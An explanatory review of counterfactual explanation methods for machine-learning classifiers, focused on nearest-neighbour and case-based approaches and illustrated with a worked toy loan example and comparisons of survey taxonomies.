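# Instance-Based Counterfactual Explanations: Nearest-Neighbour and Case-Based Methods and Their Place Among Counterfactual Algorithms

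## Counterfactual explanations and the two places their examples come from

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a model would have had to differ for the model to give a different output. The standard example is a bank that uses a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into classes, to decide on loans. The classifier refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. She learns one fact about how the model behaves close to her own application, which can be enough for her to contest the refusal or plan a second attempt, even though she learns nothing about how the model works inside.

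Every counterfactual explanation needs an example of an applicant, real or invented, whom the model would have treated differently. Most algorithms build one by searching the space of possible inputs for a nearby point where the decision changes. Instance-based algorithms (also called "nearest-neighbour" or "case-based") instead use recorded data, usually the model's training data. They either return a past applicant's record unchanged or borrow from it. The standard reference for the first approach is *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who wanted explanations that companies could give people without disclosing their models. The second approach has roots in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by looking up old ones.

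### The definition

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation by a template. The model gave score p because certain variables had certain values; if those variables had taken other values, with all the rest constant, it would have given score p′. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, a survey with a benchmark, puts this formally. Write f for the model and x for the query, the input whose prediction needs explaining. A counterfactual is then an instance x′ such that

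f(x′) ≠ f(x), and the difference between x and x′ is minimal.

Guidotti deliberately leaves "minimal" open. A large change to one feature (an attribute of the input, such as income) and slight changes to four features can both count as small, and which sense is appropriate depends on the application. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, state the definition as "minimise the cost of the change, subject to the model giving the wanted outcome" and find that this basic form is still widely used.

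In life, features change together, but a counterfactual defined "with all the rest constant" need not reflect this. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) gives the example of advice to obtain a higher degree while getting younger. Wachter and colleagues knowingly accepted this limitation, arguing that an accurate causal model of, say, age, body mass and number of pregnancies is very hard to build and even harder to explain to a lay person.

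### Building the example with an optimiser

The 2017 method turns the definition into a quantity to minimise:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the wanted output, d is a distance and λ is a weight. The first term uses the squared difference between the output for the candidate x′ and the wanted output. The second is the candidate's distance from the query. When λ is small, the total is lowest at the query itself, even though the output there is not the wanted one. Raising λ increases the penalty for missing the wanted output.

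An optimiser starts from a random x′ and repeatedly nudges its feature values in whichever direction lowers the sum. It then looks at the model's output, and if that is still too far from y′ it raises λ and goes again. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starts and keep the best result. For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

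where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median distance of the recorded values from their own median. Dividing by it lets a feature that varies widely across the data move further for the same price. Summing absolute differences (the L1 or Manhattan distance) instead of squared ones tends to concentrate the change in a few features.

Their test on law-school data shows how much the distance matters. A small neural network predicts first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a plain squared distance, the optimiser set race, coded 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 fixed that, but some answers then contained a grade-point average of −1.6 or 8.4. With the MAD-scaled distance, and race still held to 0 or 1, earlier grades did not change and the answers were short. For example, the first student would have had an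 average prediction with an exam score of 34.0 instead of 39.0.

If the model outputs a probability and the target y′ is 1, the squared term still penalises a candidate after the decision has flipped at 0.5, so the person gets advice to change more than necessary. Mothilal and colleagues therefore replace it with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the candidate is a fixed margin past the threshold.

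Whatever the choice of loss, finding the closest counterfactual is also computationally hard for ensembles of models and for most single models (decision trees are among the exceptions). Artelt and colleagues point out that existing methods usually find some input with the desired outcome but cannot guarantee that it is the nearest.

### A distance for mixed data

Loan files mix numbers with categories such as housing type, and many instance-based methods need a distance that copes with both. A common choice is the heterogeneous Euclidean-overlap metric, HEOM. For each feature it gives

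- 0 or 1 for a categorical feature, according to whether the two values are the same or different;
- |a − b| / range for a numerical feature, where the range is the largest recorded value minus the smallest.

Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) compute the total as a sum over features in *NICE*, an instance-based algorithm discussed again later. Wilson and Martinez's original version, in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, instead takes the square root of the summed squares and counts an unknown value as a difference of 1. From here on, HEOM means the plain sum.

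Each feature normally contributes between 0 and 1, though a query outside the recorded range can push a numerical feature above 1. The treatment of categories is crude, because moving from rented to owned housing adds as much distance as moving income across its entire range, and every category change counts the same however hard it is to bring about. Wilson and Martinez themselves call the handling of categories overly simplistic. MAD scaling fails when more than half of the records share one value of a feature, because the feature's MAD is then zero and the formula divides by zero.

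### A toy loan

The comparisons of methods from here on use a made-up lender. It scores each applicant as income/10 + years employed − debt/5, with money in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 5.5. The feature ranges are 50 for income, 20 for debt and 10 for years. The example has one query and a case base (the stored cases with their outcomes) of three cases.

| | Income | Debt | Years employed | Score | Outcome |
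|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 30 | 10 | 2 | 3.0 | refused |
| Case A | 40 | 6 | 4 | 6.8 | approved |
| Case B | 35 | 15 | 1 | 1.5 | refused |
| Case C | 80 | 15 | 1 | 6.0 | approved |

The query and case B differ by 5/50 in income, 5/20 in debt and 1/10 in years, so their HEOM distance is 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.45.

The query is 2.5 points short. Raising income from 30 to 55 would make up the difference, at a distance of 25/50 = 0.5, and so would raising years from 2 to 4.5, at a distance of 2.5/10 = 0.25. Clearing all the debt would add only 2 points. One unit of distance adds 10 points through years, 5 through income and 4 through debt, so any combination of changes would need a greater distance than changing years alone. An optimiser that is free to choose any values therefore raises years to 4.5 and changes nothing else.

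The role of λ is easy to follow here, taking the score as f, 5.5 as y′ and HEOM as d. The loss is lowest when the optimiser adds 2.5 − 0.05/λ years. At λ = 0.02 that is nothing at all. At λ = 0.1 it is 2 years, for a score of 5.0, and at λ = 10 it is 2.495 years, for a score of 5.495. The answer creeps up on 4.5 from below without ever arriving, so a program that accepts "close enough" at 5.495 has produced an applicant whom the lender would still refuse. A careful implementation checks the decision itself as well as the gap. (With squared differences the optimiser would have spread the change over all three features, ending near income 34.4, debt 8.6 and years 3.8.)

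The applicant in the explanation is invented, since no stored case has 4.5 years of employment. Case A has 4 years, and cases B and C have 1 year each.

### Taking the example from recorded cases

The invented value is harmless here, because 4.5 years in a job is an ordinary figure, but some invented values are unrealistic. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) mentions an explanation in which a seller is told that the house would fetch more with 2.32 bedrooms. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) attributes such values to "blind" perturbation, which changes the query without considering other known cases, and proposes drawing counterfactuals from the case base instead. Stored cases have what the paper calls "inherent plausibility" because they actually happened.

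A native counterfactual is one that already exists as a stored case. The simplest instance-based method returns the nearest unlike neighbour, the stored case closest to the query among those with a different outcome. A synthetic counterfactual is one that an algorithm constructs and is not in the data. The optimiser's applicant with 4.5 years is synthetic, and so is an applicant who combines the income of one stored case with the debt of another. Smyth and Keane add a second pair of terms to distinguish these two kinds. Endogenous counterfactuals use only feature values that occur in the data, while exogenous ones may contain generated values, such as the 4.5 years or the 2.32 bedrooms. Every native counterfactual is therefore endogenous, but a synthetic one can be either.

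Synthetic counterfactuals are built mostly because good native ones are scarce, even though stored cases are already plausible. Keane and Smyth took 20 standard datasets and compared cases on opposite sides of a decision boundary, counting a pair as good if it differed in at most two features. In nearly every dataset, good pairs made up less than 1% of the total, and most pairs differed in more than five features. Treating values within 1% of each other as equal raised the share of good pairs, but it typically stayed very low. The rate per pair overstates the scarcity for any one query, which needs only one good partner among perhaps thousands of cases, but sparse data still leave many queries without a close one. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) also notes this low density, but finds it surprising that so little work explores native counterfactuals, given that even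 recent image generators had failed to produce plausible counterfactuals consistently.

### What counts as a good counterfactual

Researchers judge both kinds of method by roughly the same properties. The formulas below mostly follow Guidotti, with C for the set of counterfactuals that a method returns for a query and m for the number of features.

A counterfactual x′ must at least be valid, meaning f(x′) ≠ f(x). When there are more than two classes, a method can accept any change of class or require a particular one. In instance-based methods, the outcome in a stored record can also differ from the model's prediction for that record. For example, a past applicant may have received a loan that the present model would refuse, so that record does not help explain the present model.

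Coverage is the share of queries for which a method finds an acceptable counterfactual:

coverage = queries with at least one acceptable counterfactual / all queries

Studies differ in which counterfactuals they accept. Smyth and Keane require at most two (in some runs three) changed features, so their coverage figures are not comparable with those of a method that accepts any valid counterfactual. Brughmans and colleagues want 100% coverage. They argue that an algorithm that can explain only some refusals is of no use to a lender, because United States law requires lenders to give reasons for refusals.

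Proximity is how small the distance is between query and counterfactual, which for a set is the average

(1/|C|) Σ d(x, x′)

with lower values better. The toy optimiser scores 0.25. Any such figure depends on the distance behind it, so 0.25 under HEOM and 0.25 under MAD scaling mean different things.

Sparsity is how few features differ. As a fraction it is

(1/(|C|·m)) Σ (number of features in which x′ differs from x)

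which for the toy optimiser is 1/3. Keane and Smyth illustrate the appeal with a drink-driving predictor. A man over the limit after six units in one hour can make sense of a counterfactual in which he drank the same amount over an hour and a half. A counterfactual in which a woman drank slightly more over three hours on a full stomach leaves him guessing which difference mattered. Their cut-off of two features rests on research into how people learn categories, and they note that nobody had specifically tested the argument for explanations of AI models. Sparsity is also blind to size: as Brughmans and colleagues observe, a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise are equally sparse.

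Plausibility, how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real data, is the hardest of these to pin down. Wachter and colleagues already saw the need for it. The computation that finds a counterfactual for an image classifier is essentially the one that finds an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that people see no difference while the model changes its answer, and they conclude that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much as being close. Guidotti measures implausibility as the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest member z of the known data X:

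(1/|C|) Σ min d(x′, z), with z ranging over X

The stored case nearest to the toy optimiser's counterfactual is A, at a distance of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.45. A native counterfactual always gets a perfect score of 0 because its nearest stored case is itself, even if that record is highly unusual or contains a typing error. Other proxies include the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, and an autoencoder's error in rebuilding the counterfactual. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress and rebuild the data. Unlike the endogenous label, these measures can detect when values that each occur in the data never occur together. Brughmans and colleagues warn that a mix of two real cases can have a larger autoencoder error than either case.

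Diversity applies when a method returns several counterfactuals. Three that put the necessary income at $14,800, $15,000 and $15,100 are worth little more than one. Mothilal and colleagues measure diversity as

det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

and cᵢ and cⱼ are two of the counterfactuals. For a pair at distance d this works out at 1 − 1/(1 + d)². In the toy loan, "4.5 years employed" and "income of 55" lie 0.75 apart and score 0.67, while "4.5 years" and "4.6 years" score 0.02. If any two members of a larger set coincide, the determinant is zero. An average of pairwise distances, which Guidotti uses, can hide such a duplicate, and *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) reports the smallest pairwise distance beside the average to show whether any two are too alike. Smyth and Keane count the fraction of all features that appear among the changes. Recent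 work still sets diversity against closeness in a single objective, as Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, do.

Actionability asks whether the person can make the change. Given a list of alterable features, the measure is

(number of counterfactuals that change only listed features) / k

where k is the number of counterfactuals requested. Mothilal and colleagues let users supply the list, or set limits such as a ceiling on income. A yes-or-no list is a blunt tool, though. Years of employment would probably be on it, and yet the toy optimiser's advice amounts to keeping a job and waiting two and a half years. Locking features also hides things. In the law-school test the counterfactuals for black students included a change of race, which is useless as advice but is direct evidence that the prediction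 depended on race.

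## How surveys sort counterfactual algorithms

These measures apply to a finished counterfactual, whatever method produced it. Surveys also sort the methods themselves, but their terms are inconsistent. FACE, for example, picks a stored case that the person could reach through other, similar cases. One survey lists it under "instance-based" methods and another under "instance-centric" ones, although the two terms mean nearly opposite things, and a third classes it as a heuristic. These labels reflect different sorting criteria, not a real disagreement about FACE. Different surveys sort algorithms by how they search, what theory they come from, what access they need or which properties their output has.

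### Guidotti's five search strategies

Guidotti asks how an algorithm finds its counterfactual, and distinguishes five strategies:

- Brute force tries every combination of values on a grid. Ten values for each of the toy lender's three features make 1,000 applicants to test, but ten values for each of 20 features make 10²⁰, so hardly anyone uses it.
- Optimisation puts the desired properties into a loss function and leaves the minimising to an existing algorithm. The method of Wachter and colleagues is the standard example, but the class also includes methods that translate the model into constraints for an exact solver.
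- Heuristic search improves a candidate step by step, each time making whichever change looks best at that moment. ViCE, for instance, divides each feature into bins and repeatedly moves one feature to a neighbouring bin, choosing the move that shifts the prediction most, until the decision changes.
- Instance-based methods select the most similar examples from a dataset.
- Decision-tree methods train a tree to imitate the model and look for a branch that ends in the other outcome. The conditions on that branch which the query does not meet are the ones that would have to change.

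In Guidotti's main table, 30 of the 60 entries use optimisation, 20 heuristic search, five decision trees and one brute force. The other four are instance-based: NNCE, CBCE, FACE and NICE. NNCE, the nearest-neighbour counterfactual explainer, returns the closest stored cases with a different outcome, as does the What-If Tool, an interactive program for inspecting models. CBCE, Guidotti's name for Keane and Smyth's method, adapts pairs of stored cases. NICE copies feature values from a neighbour into the query.

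He admits that the boundaries between classes are not sharp. Instance-based and tree methods could both count as heuristic search, and he separates them only to give them more attention. His definition of the instance-based class also doesn't fit every method he puts in it. NNCE and FACE select examples from a dataset, but CBCE and NICE build new ones, and an applicant who combines values from two records may not resemble any real person. All four methods take their values from existing records. The class is therefore defined by the source of the values rather than by how the methods search, which explains much of the difficulty in classifying the borderline methods below.

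Besides the strategy, the table shows whether each method works with any model, which data it accepts, whether it guarantees validity, whether it can handle categorical features, actionability and causal relations, and whether its output is exogenous. The table has no label for plausibility. Guidotti thinks only endogenous methods guarantee it, since a penalty in a loss function discourages implausible values without ruling them out. This seems to overstate what endogenous methods guarantee, because they can still combine real values that never occur together.

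Methods with different strategies can also share the endogenous label. TBCE, one of the tree methods, finds a suitable branch and then picks the nearest stored case in it, so its answer can be as endogenous as NNCE's. NNCE can also produce exogenous answers. If the nearest case has a different age, the program may put the query's own age back, since nobody can change their age, and the result is no longer a recorded person. It may no longer be valid either, so the program has to run it through the model again. The oddest entry is Polyjuice, which rewrites sentences with the language model GPT-2. Guidotti describes it as endogenous because its sentences must be grammatical.

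Still, the scheme is useful for choosing a varied set of explainers, which requires knowing only that the classes differ, not which is best. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, adopt it without the brute-force class, while calling it "only one of many". They run several explainers on the same query, choosing ones that work on different principles because they expect such methods to make different trade-offs. They then filter out counterfactuals that are invalid or not actionable. Next they remove every counterfactual that another one at least equals on all criteria and beats on at least one, which shrinks the set by about 80% on average. From the remainder, they select the counterfactual closest to a hypothetical ideal with the best score on every criterion.

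### "Instance-centric" is about the query

Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, group 26 algorithms by the theory that each derives from. Their interest was "causability", the degree to which an explanation gives a person a causal understanding, so they cared more about a method's theoretical parentage than about its search procedure. They announce six groups and then list seven:

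- instance-centric methods, which minimise a distance from the query;
- constraint-centric methods, which state the problem as a set of constraints to satisfy;
- genetic-centric methods, which breed and mutate a population of candidates;
- regression-centric methods, which fit a simple regression around the query and use its weights;
- game-theory-centric methods, which use Shapley values, a way of dividing the credit for a prediction among the features;
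- case-based reasoning;
- probabilistic-centric methods, which use random walks, autoencoders or graphical models (in one place the name of this group is "network-centric").

The "instance" in "instance-centric" means the query, not a stored instance. The instance-centric group consists of Wachter and colleagues' method and its relatives, which mostly generate synthetic counterfactuals. Methods that retrieve examples from data belong under "case-based reasoning", whose only member is Keane and Smyth's method. From here on, "instance-based" refers to stored data, as Guidotti uses it.

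Chou and colleagues consider instance-centric methods especially likely to fail on plausibility, feasibility and diversity, but believe that case-based methods can easily achieve all three, so confusing the two terms reverses their conclusion. FACE fits awkwardly in the instance-centric group. It minimises a distance, the length of a path through the data, but returns only stored cases.

The praise for case-based methods also needs some caution. Chou and colleagues use "plausibility" to mean roughly what other authors call actionability, which requires that a counterfactual not change a person's race or gender. Retrieval does not prevent such changes, because the most similar approved applicant may well be of the other sex. Their case-based group also has only one member, so it is weak evidence about case-based methods in general.

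Their search method may partly explain why that group is so small. They searched three databases for papers that contained "artificial intelligence", some form of "explain", "interpretable" or "XAI", and some form of "cause" or "counterfactual". An older paper on nearest unlike neighbours might use neither of the last two terms, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that their keywords may have missed relevant work. Guidotti thought a systematic keyword search was practically impossible because the field used too many names for the same thing, so he started with well-cited papers and followed their references and citations for up to two steps.

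### Surveys without an instance-based class

Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, are concerned with "recourse", a person's ability to get an unfavourable decision changed. They too sort algorithms by the tool that does the searching, into five families:

- gradient-based methods follow the slope of the loss;
- model-based methods train a second model, once, to turn any query into a counterfactual;
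- search-based methods divide up the input space or use integer programming;
- verification-based methods ask a logic solver whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance, then change the distance and ask again;
- heuristic methods include genetic algorithms and FACE's search for a shortest path.

None of these families is for stored cases. They come in earlier, when Karimi and colleagues write down the problem to solve. In the notation used so far, it is to find

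x′ = argmin d(x, z), over all z in P with f(z) ≠ f(x),

where P is the set of instances that count as plausible. There are three common ways to restrict P. "Domain-consistency" requires every feature to have a permitted value, which would exclude the grade-point average of −1.6 in the law-school test. "Density-consistency" requires the counterfactual to lie where data are common. With "prototypical-consistency" it must be in the dataset itself or close to a typical example from it.

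Under this formula, an optimiser's counterfactual and the nearest unlike neighbour are solutions to the same problem with different sets P. In the toy loan, if P contains every conceivable applicant, the answer is the query with 4.5 years of employment, at a distance of 0.25. If P contains only the three stored cases, the answer is case A, at a distance of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. The smaller P also makes the problem much easier, because searching the whole input space is usually hard, whereas a program can check each record in a list and keep the best one. Karimi and colleagues' table accordingly gives "brute force" as the tool for "Nearest Observable", the entry that corresponds to the What-If Tool. (This search runs over records, whereas Guidotti's "brute force" runs over a grid of invented values.) The formula fits the adapting methods less neatly, since the applicants they construct are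 generally not in the dataset.

Their table also records what access each method needs. Wachter and colleagues' optimiser needs the model's gradients, while Growing Spheres, a random search around the query, needs only the model's outputs. The What-If Tool needs the dataset, and Keane and Smyth's method needs both the dataset and the model's outputs. These requirements limit who can produce an explanation. Karimi and colleagues think an organisation is unlikely to give its training data to a third party. A consumer group could perhaps run Growing Spheres against a lender's online application form, if the lender allowed enough attempts, but it would need the lender's files to find the nearest approved applicant. The table lists only the model's outputs for FACE, but FACE must also need the dataset because its graph consists of data points.

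Karimi and colleagues distinguish between asking what profile would have got a refused applicant the loan and asking what actions would have led to that profile. The second question is harder because answering it requires a causal model of how one feature affects another. They consider it more important for recourse, although most of the literature deals only with the first. A stored case also answers only the first, because it describes a profile and not the actions that lead to it. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a Middle Eastern PhD student whom the United States refuses a visa for a conference. Students from other countries with similar records probably did get visas, so the counterfactual is plausible, but the student cannot change their place of birth.

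*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) compares algorithms from 39 papers against a rubric instead of sorting them into search classes. The rubric has columns for the access needed to the model, the kinds of model covered, the number of counterfactuals per query, sparsity, closeness to the data, causal relations and a few other properties. Stored cases matter mainly in the column on closeness to the data, where 11 of the 29 algorithms in the main table get a "yes". Some of the 11 train an autoencoder on the data, some limit the distance to the nearest training points, Keane and Smyth's method combines existing records, and FACE generates no new records. The table gives all of these the same "yes", with a footnote only for FACE.

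FACE and Keane and Smyth's method get the same marks in every column except sparsity. The table is useful to a developer who wants an algorithm for a particular model. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to show customers real records, because it has no column for access to the training data and lists both FACE and Growing Spheres simply as "black-box". It also casts doubt on Chou and colleagues' claim that Keane and Smyth's method guarantees diversity. According to Verma and colleagues, the method returns one counterfactual per query, and diversity requires at least two.

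### Four ideas, and a broader definition

A looser way to sort methods is by the idea that inspired them. Four ideas lie behind most of the early work: keep the counterfactual close to the query, change the right features (such as those the person controls), stay within the distribution of the data, and start from real instances. A program can apply the last, "instance-guided" idea directly, by presenting a neighbour as the counterfactual, or indirectly, by adapting stored instances into a new one.

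Ideas, unlike classes, can overlap, so one algorithm may follow several. NICE starts from a real neighbour and can also be set to favour closeness, sparsity or plausibility. FACE looks for dense regions and returns a stored case. Because of this overlap, the scheme is poor for sorting papers into separate groups, but it does group retrieval and adaptation methods together, which Guidotti's definition of the instance-based class does not.

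Recent work uses both versions. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the direct one, defining the explanation as the nearest training case whose label differs from the model's prediction for the query. This definition does not guarantee validity, because it relies on the case's stored label, and the model may still predict the same class for that case as for the query.

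*What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of counterfactuals for time series, keeps an instance-based class but widens it to include any method that incorporates real examples from the dataset. Its main members are adapting methods. Native Guide takes a nearest unlike neighbour and adapts the stretches of the series that matter most, and CELS adds a learned map of which time steps it may change. The survey describes such methods as easier for practitioners to trust, but notes that they favour frequent patterns in the data and can overlook rare, equally valid alternatives. The toy loan illustrates this drawback, since the smallest valid change is to years of employment alone and no stored case differs from the query only in that feature.

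### Borderline methods

The table below shows how four surveys and papers classify eight methods. The last column comes from the NICE paper, in which Brughmans and colleagues sort possible competitors to NICE into gradient descent, neighbour-based methods, genetic algorithms and SAT solvers (programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold). A dash means the method is not classified in that scheme.

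| Method | Guidotti | Chou and colleagues | Karimi and colleagues | Brughmans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | instance-based | – | brute force | neighbour-based |
| Keane and Smyth | instance-based | case-based reasoning | heuristic | neighbour-based |
| FACE | instance-based | instance-centric | graph and heuristic | – |
| NICE | instance-based | – | – | neighbour-based |
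| Growing Spheres | heuristic search | instance-centric | heuristic | neighbour-based |
| SEDC | heuristic search | regression-centric | heuristic | neighbour-based |
| Goyal and colleagues' image patches | heuristic search | – | greedy search | – |
| Prototype-guided optimisation | optimisation | instance-centric | gradient optimisation | gradient descent |

The label "neighbour-based" is most misleading for Growing Spheres. The program scatters random points in a ball around the query and halves the radius until every point in the ball has the query's outcome. It then searches outwards in layers until it finds points with a different outcome, and returns the nearest one. In the toy loan, with each feature divided by its range, the lender refuses every applicant within a straight-line distance of 0.21 from the query. The first approvals appear just beyond that, near the applicant whom an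 optimiser with squared differences would choose. The program does not use cases A, B and C, except perhaps to set the scales. Brughmans and colleagues themselves note that Growing Spheres does not rely on existing data, so "neighbour-based" can only mean that it searches the neighbourhood of the query.

The same loose usage affects how common these methods appear to be. Brughmans and colleagues conclude that gradient descent and neighbour-based heuristics are the two most common types of algorithm, while only four of Guidotti's 60 entries are instance-based. Both can be true, since "neighbour-based" includes much of what Guidotti classifies as heuristic search.

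SEDC has three different labels in four columns. It began in 2014 as a way to explain the classification of documents by removing words until the class changed. The version for tables replaces feature values with the feature's mean, or with its most common value if the feature is a category. According to Brughmans and colleagues, the optimisation is very similar to that of the version of NICE that aims for sparsity, but NICE takes its replacement values from the nearest unlike neighbour. This difference is large in practice. The toy case base has a mean income of 51.7, a mean debt of 12 and a mean of 2 years employed. SEDC's best option with these values is to raise income alone, which gives a score of 5.17, and the lender still refuses. There need not be any person in the records who has the mean value. Two nearly identical searches can therefore differ in whether they use stored or generated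 values, so I would not expect any taxonomy of search strategies to isolate the instance-based methods cleanly.

Goyal and colleagues' method explains an image classifier by pasting patches from an image of another class into the query image. Guidotti classes it as heuristic search because it uses a greedy procedure to choose which patches to swap. But the patches come from a real image, just as NICE takes values from real rows of a table, though Goyal's method picks that image at random instead of looking for a neighbour. Guidotti's survey describes the method as working with any model, while Karimi and colleagues' survey says that it needs the model's internals.

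Prototype-guided optimisation, by Van Looveren and Klaise, sits at the other edge. An autoencoder compresses the data, and the program averages the compressed versions of the k stored cases of a class that lie nearest to the query. This average is the class's prototype. The loss then has the usual terms for the prediction, the size of the change and the fit to the data, plus one more:

θ · ‖ENC(x′) − prototype‖²

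where ENC is the compression step and θ is a weight. The extra term pulls the candidate towards the prototype, which also speeds up the search. Stored cases thus influence where the optimiser goes, but it still chooses every value in the answer itself. All four columns of the table put it with the methods that minimise a loss or a distance, and rightly so if the question is how it searches.

NICE would fit under heuristic search because it searches greedily, changing one feature at a time, but every value it can introduce comes from one stored neighbour.

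### How much of the stored case survives

It is more useful to sort instance-based methods by how much of the stored case remains in the counterfactual. NNCE returns the whole case. FACE does too, but its choice of case depends on the path to it as well as the distance. Keane and Smyth's method, NICE and Goyal and colleagues' patches combine some of the stored values with the query's own. Prototype-guided optimisation uses the stored cases only as a guide.

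The guide category needs a limit, because almost every method uses data somehow. Guidotti points out that even exogenous explainers need a reference set. A sensible limit is to include only methods for which one can name the particular stored cases that guided the answer. Methods that use a prototype qualify, since a prototype is an average of k known cases. So does the version of McGrath and colleagues' credit-scoring method that uses the query's nearest neighbours to weight each feature in the distance. (Chou and colleagues report that weights from the features' general importance gave more compact counterfactuals than weights from neighbours.) A method that only penalises a high autoencoder error does not qualify, because an autoencoder learns from every record at once.

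The toy loan example illustrates what each category produces. For the guide, case A serves as a crude stand-in for a prototype, and the query moves towards it in steps of one tenth of the original distance until the lender approves. The lender approves at the seventh step, with a score of 5.66.

| What survives | Methods | Example (income, debt, years) | Distance from query | Kind of counterfactual |
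|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole case | NNCE and the What-If Tool; TBCE if it stops at the stored case | 40, 6, 4 (case A) | 0.60 | native |
| The whole case, chosen by path | FACE | case A or case C, depending on the path | 0.60 or 1.35 | native |
| Copied values | Keane and Smyth's method; NICE; Goyal and colleagues' patches | 30, 6, 4 (debt and years from case A) | 0.40 | synthetic, usually endogenous |
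| A guide only | prototype-guided optimisation; distances weighted by neighbours | 37, 7.2, 3.4 | 0.42 | synthetic, usually exogenous |

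## What case-based reasoning contributed

Researchers in case-based reasoning were deciding how much of an old case to keep long before counterfactual explanations became popular. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe the method as solving a new problem by remembering a similar one and reusing what one knows about it. A physician recalls a patient who had the same important symptoms two weeks ago, and starts from that patient's diagnosis and treatment. A financial consultant recommends refusing a loan because the company resembles an earlier one that was in similar trouble. Aamodt and Plaza break the process into a cycle of four steps:

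1. Retrieve the most similar case or cases.
2. Reuse the old solution, either as it is or adapted to the new problem.
3. Revise the result, by testing it and repairing it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

They would not call a row of feature values with a class label a typical case. A typical case is richer, and a typical case-based method can adapt an old solution. They call methods that rely on many simple rows "instance-based". In their terms, returning the nearest unlike neighbour is instance-based, while Keane and Smyth's method is closer to case-based reasoning because it adapts stored pairs, even though it works on the same plain rows.

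### The cycle applied to a counterfactual

Case-based reasoning ordinarily starts with a known problem and looks for a solution. Its steps also work for counterfactuals, where the program starts with the desired outcome (approval) and looks for an applicant who would get it.

| Step | Solving a problem | Making a counterfactual | Toy loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | find a similar solved case | find a similar case with the wanted outcome, or a pair of cases that shows what changes the outcome | case A |
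| Reuse | apply its solution | return the case, or copy some of its values into the query | copy A's 4 years: 30, 10, 4 |
| Revise | test the solution and repair it | run the result through the model and change it further if the outcome is still the same | score 5.0, refused; copy A's debt too: 30, 6, 4, score 5.8, approved |
| Retain | store the solved case | usually left out | – |

Revising a counterfactual is much easier than revising a medical treatment. A treatment may take weeks to show whether it works, but a program can check a counterfactual immediately by running the model on it, so it can try many that fail before finding one that works.

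Keane and Smyth describe their method as retrieving, reusing and revising, without the fourth step, retaining. Leaving it out makes sense because nobody ever applied with the values 30, 6 and 4. If the program stored that applicant, a later search could return an invented person as a "real" case. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) suggest something like retaining for another purpose, adding generated counterfactuals to a model's training data.

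### Similar cases and stronger cases

The oldest way to explain a decision with cases is to show the most similar one. In the toy loan example this is case B, whom the lender also refused. This explanation isn't very convincing, because B had more debt and less time in the job than the applicant, who can reply that she is a better risk.

Suppose, for this section only, that the files also contain case D, with an income of 45, a debt of 6 and 2 years employed. D scores 5.3, so the lender refused this applicant too. D is slightly further from the query than B is (0.5 against 0.45), but it is at least as good as the query on every feature. If D was not good enough, the query isn't either. This is an a fortiori argument, which supports a conclusion by citing a stronger case than the one in dispute.

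Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, proposed choosing such cases on purpose, on the grounds that a case between the query and the decision boundary is more convincing than the nearest neighbour. Their program retrieves a set of neighbours and then ranks them again by

Utility(x, z, c) = Σₖ wₖ · ξ(xₖ, zₖ, c)

where x is the query, z a stored case, c the class and wₖ the weight of feature k. The function ξ gives the persuasive value of the difference in that feature. For a patient with a moderate temperature whom the system judges fit to go home, a past patient who went home with a much higher temperature gets a high utility. The drawback is that somebody has to write ξ by hand for every feature and class. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, a survey with a benchmark, report that in one test with users the researchers had to redefine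 it halfway through.

Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, removed most of this manual work by using the nearest unlike neighbour to locate the boundary. Of the cases that share the query's outcome, the simplest of their three versions picks the one most similar to that neighbour. In the toy loan example, the unlike neighbour is A, and the program picks D because D is 0.3 away from A while B is 0.85 away. The second version also requires the chosen case to be closer to the query than the unlike neighbour is. D meets this requirement, since it is 0.5 from the query and A is 0.6. The third version makes that comparison feature by feature.

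Since 2021 these cases have been called "semi-factuals", a term philosophers and psychologists already used for statements with "even if". For the query, the statement would be "Even if you had earned £45,000 and owed only £6,000, the lender would still have refused you." Unlike a counterfactual, a semi-factual identifies a change that doesn't cross the boundary, even though the change is large.

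Recorded semi-factuals have the same sparsity problem as native counterfactuals. Aryal and Keane compared five methods on seven tabular datasets, including a new baseline that looks for the stored case furthest from the query on one feature while trying to keep the others the same. The baseline generally found the most distant cases, but in three of the datasets all the cases it found differed from the query in more than three features.

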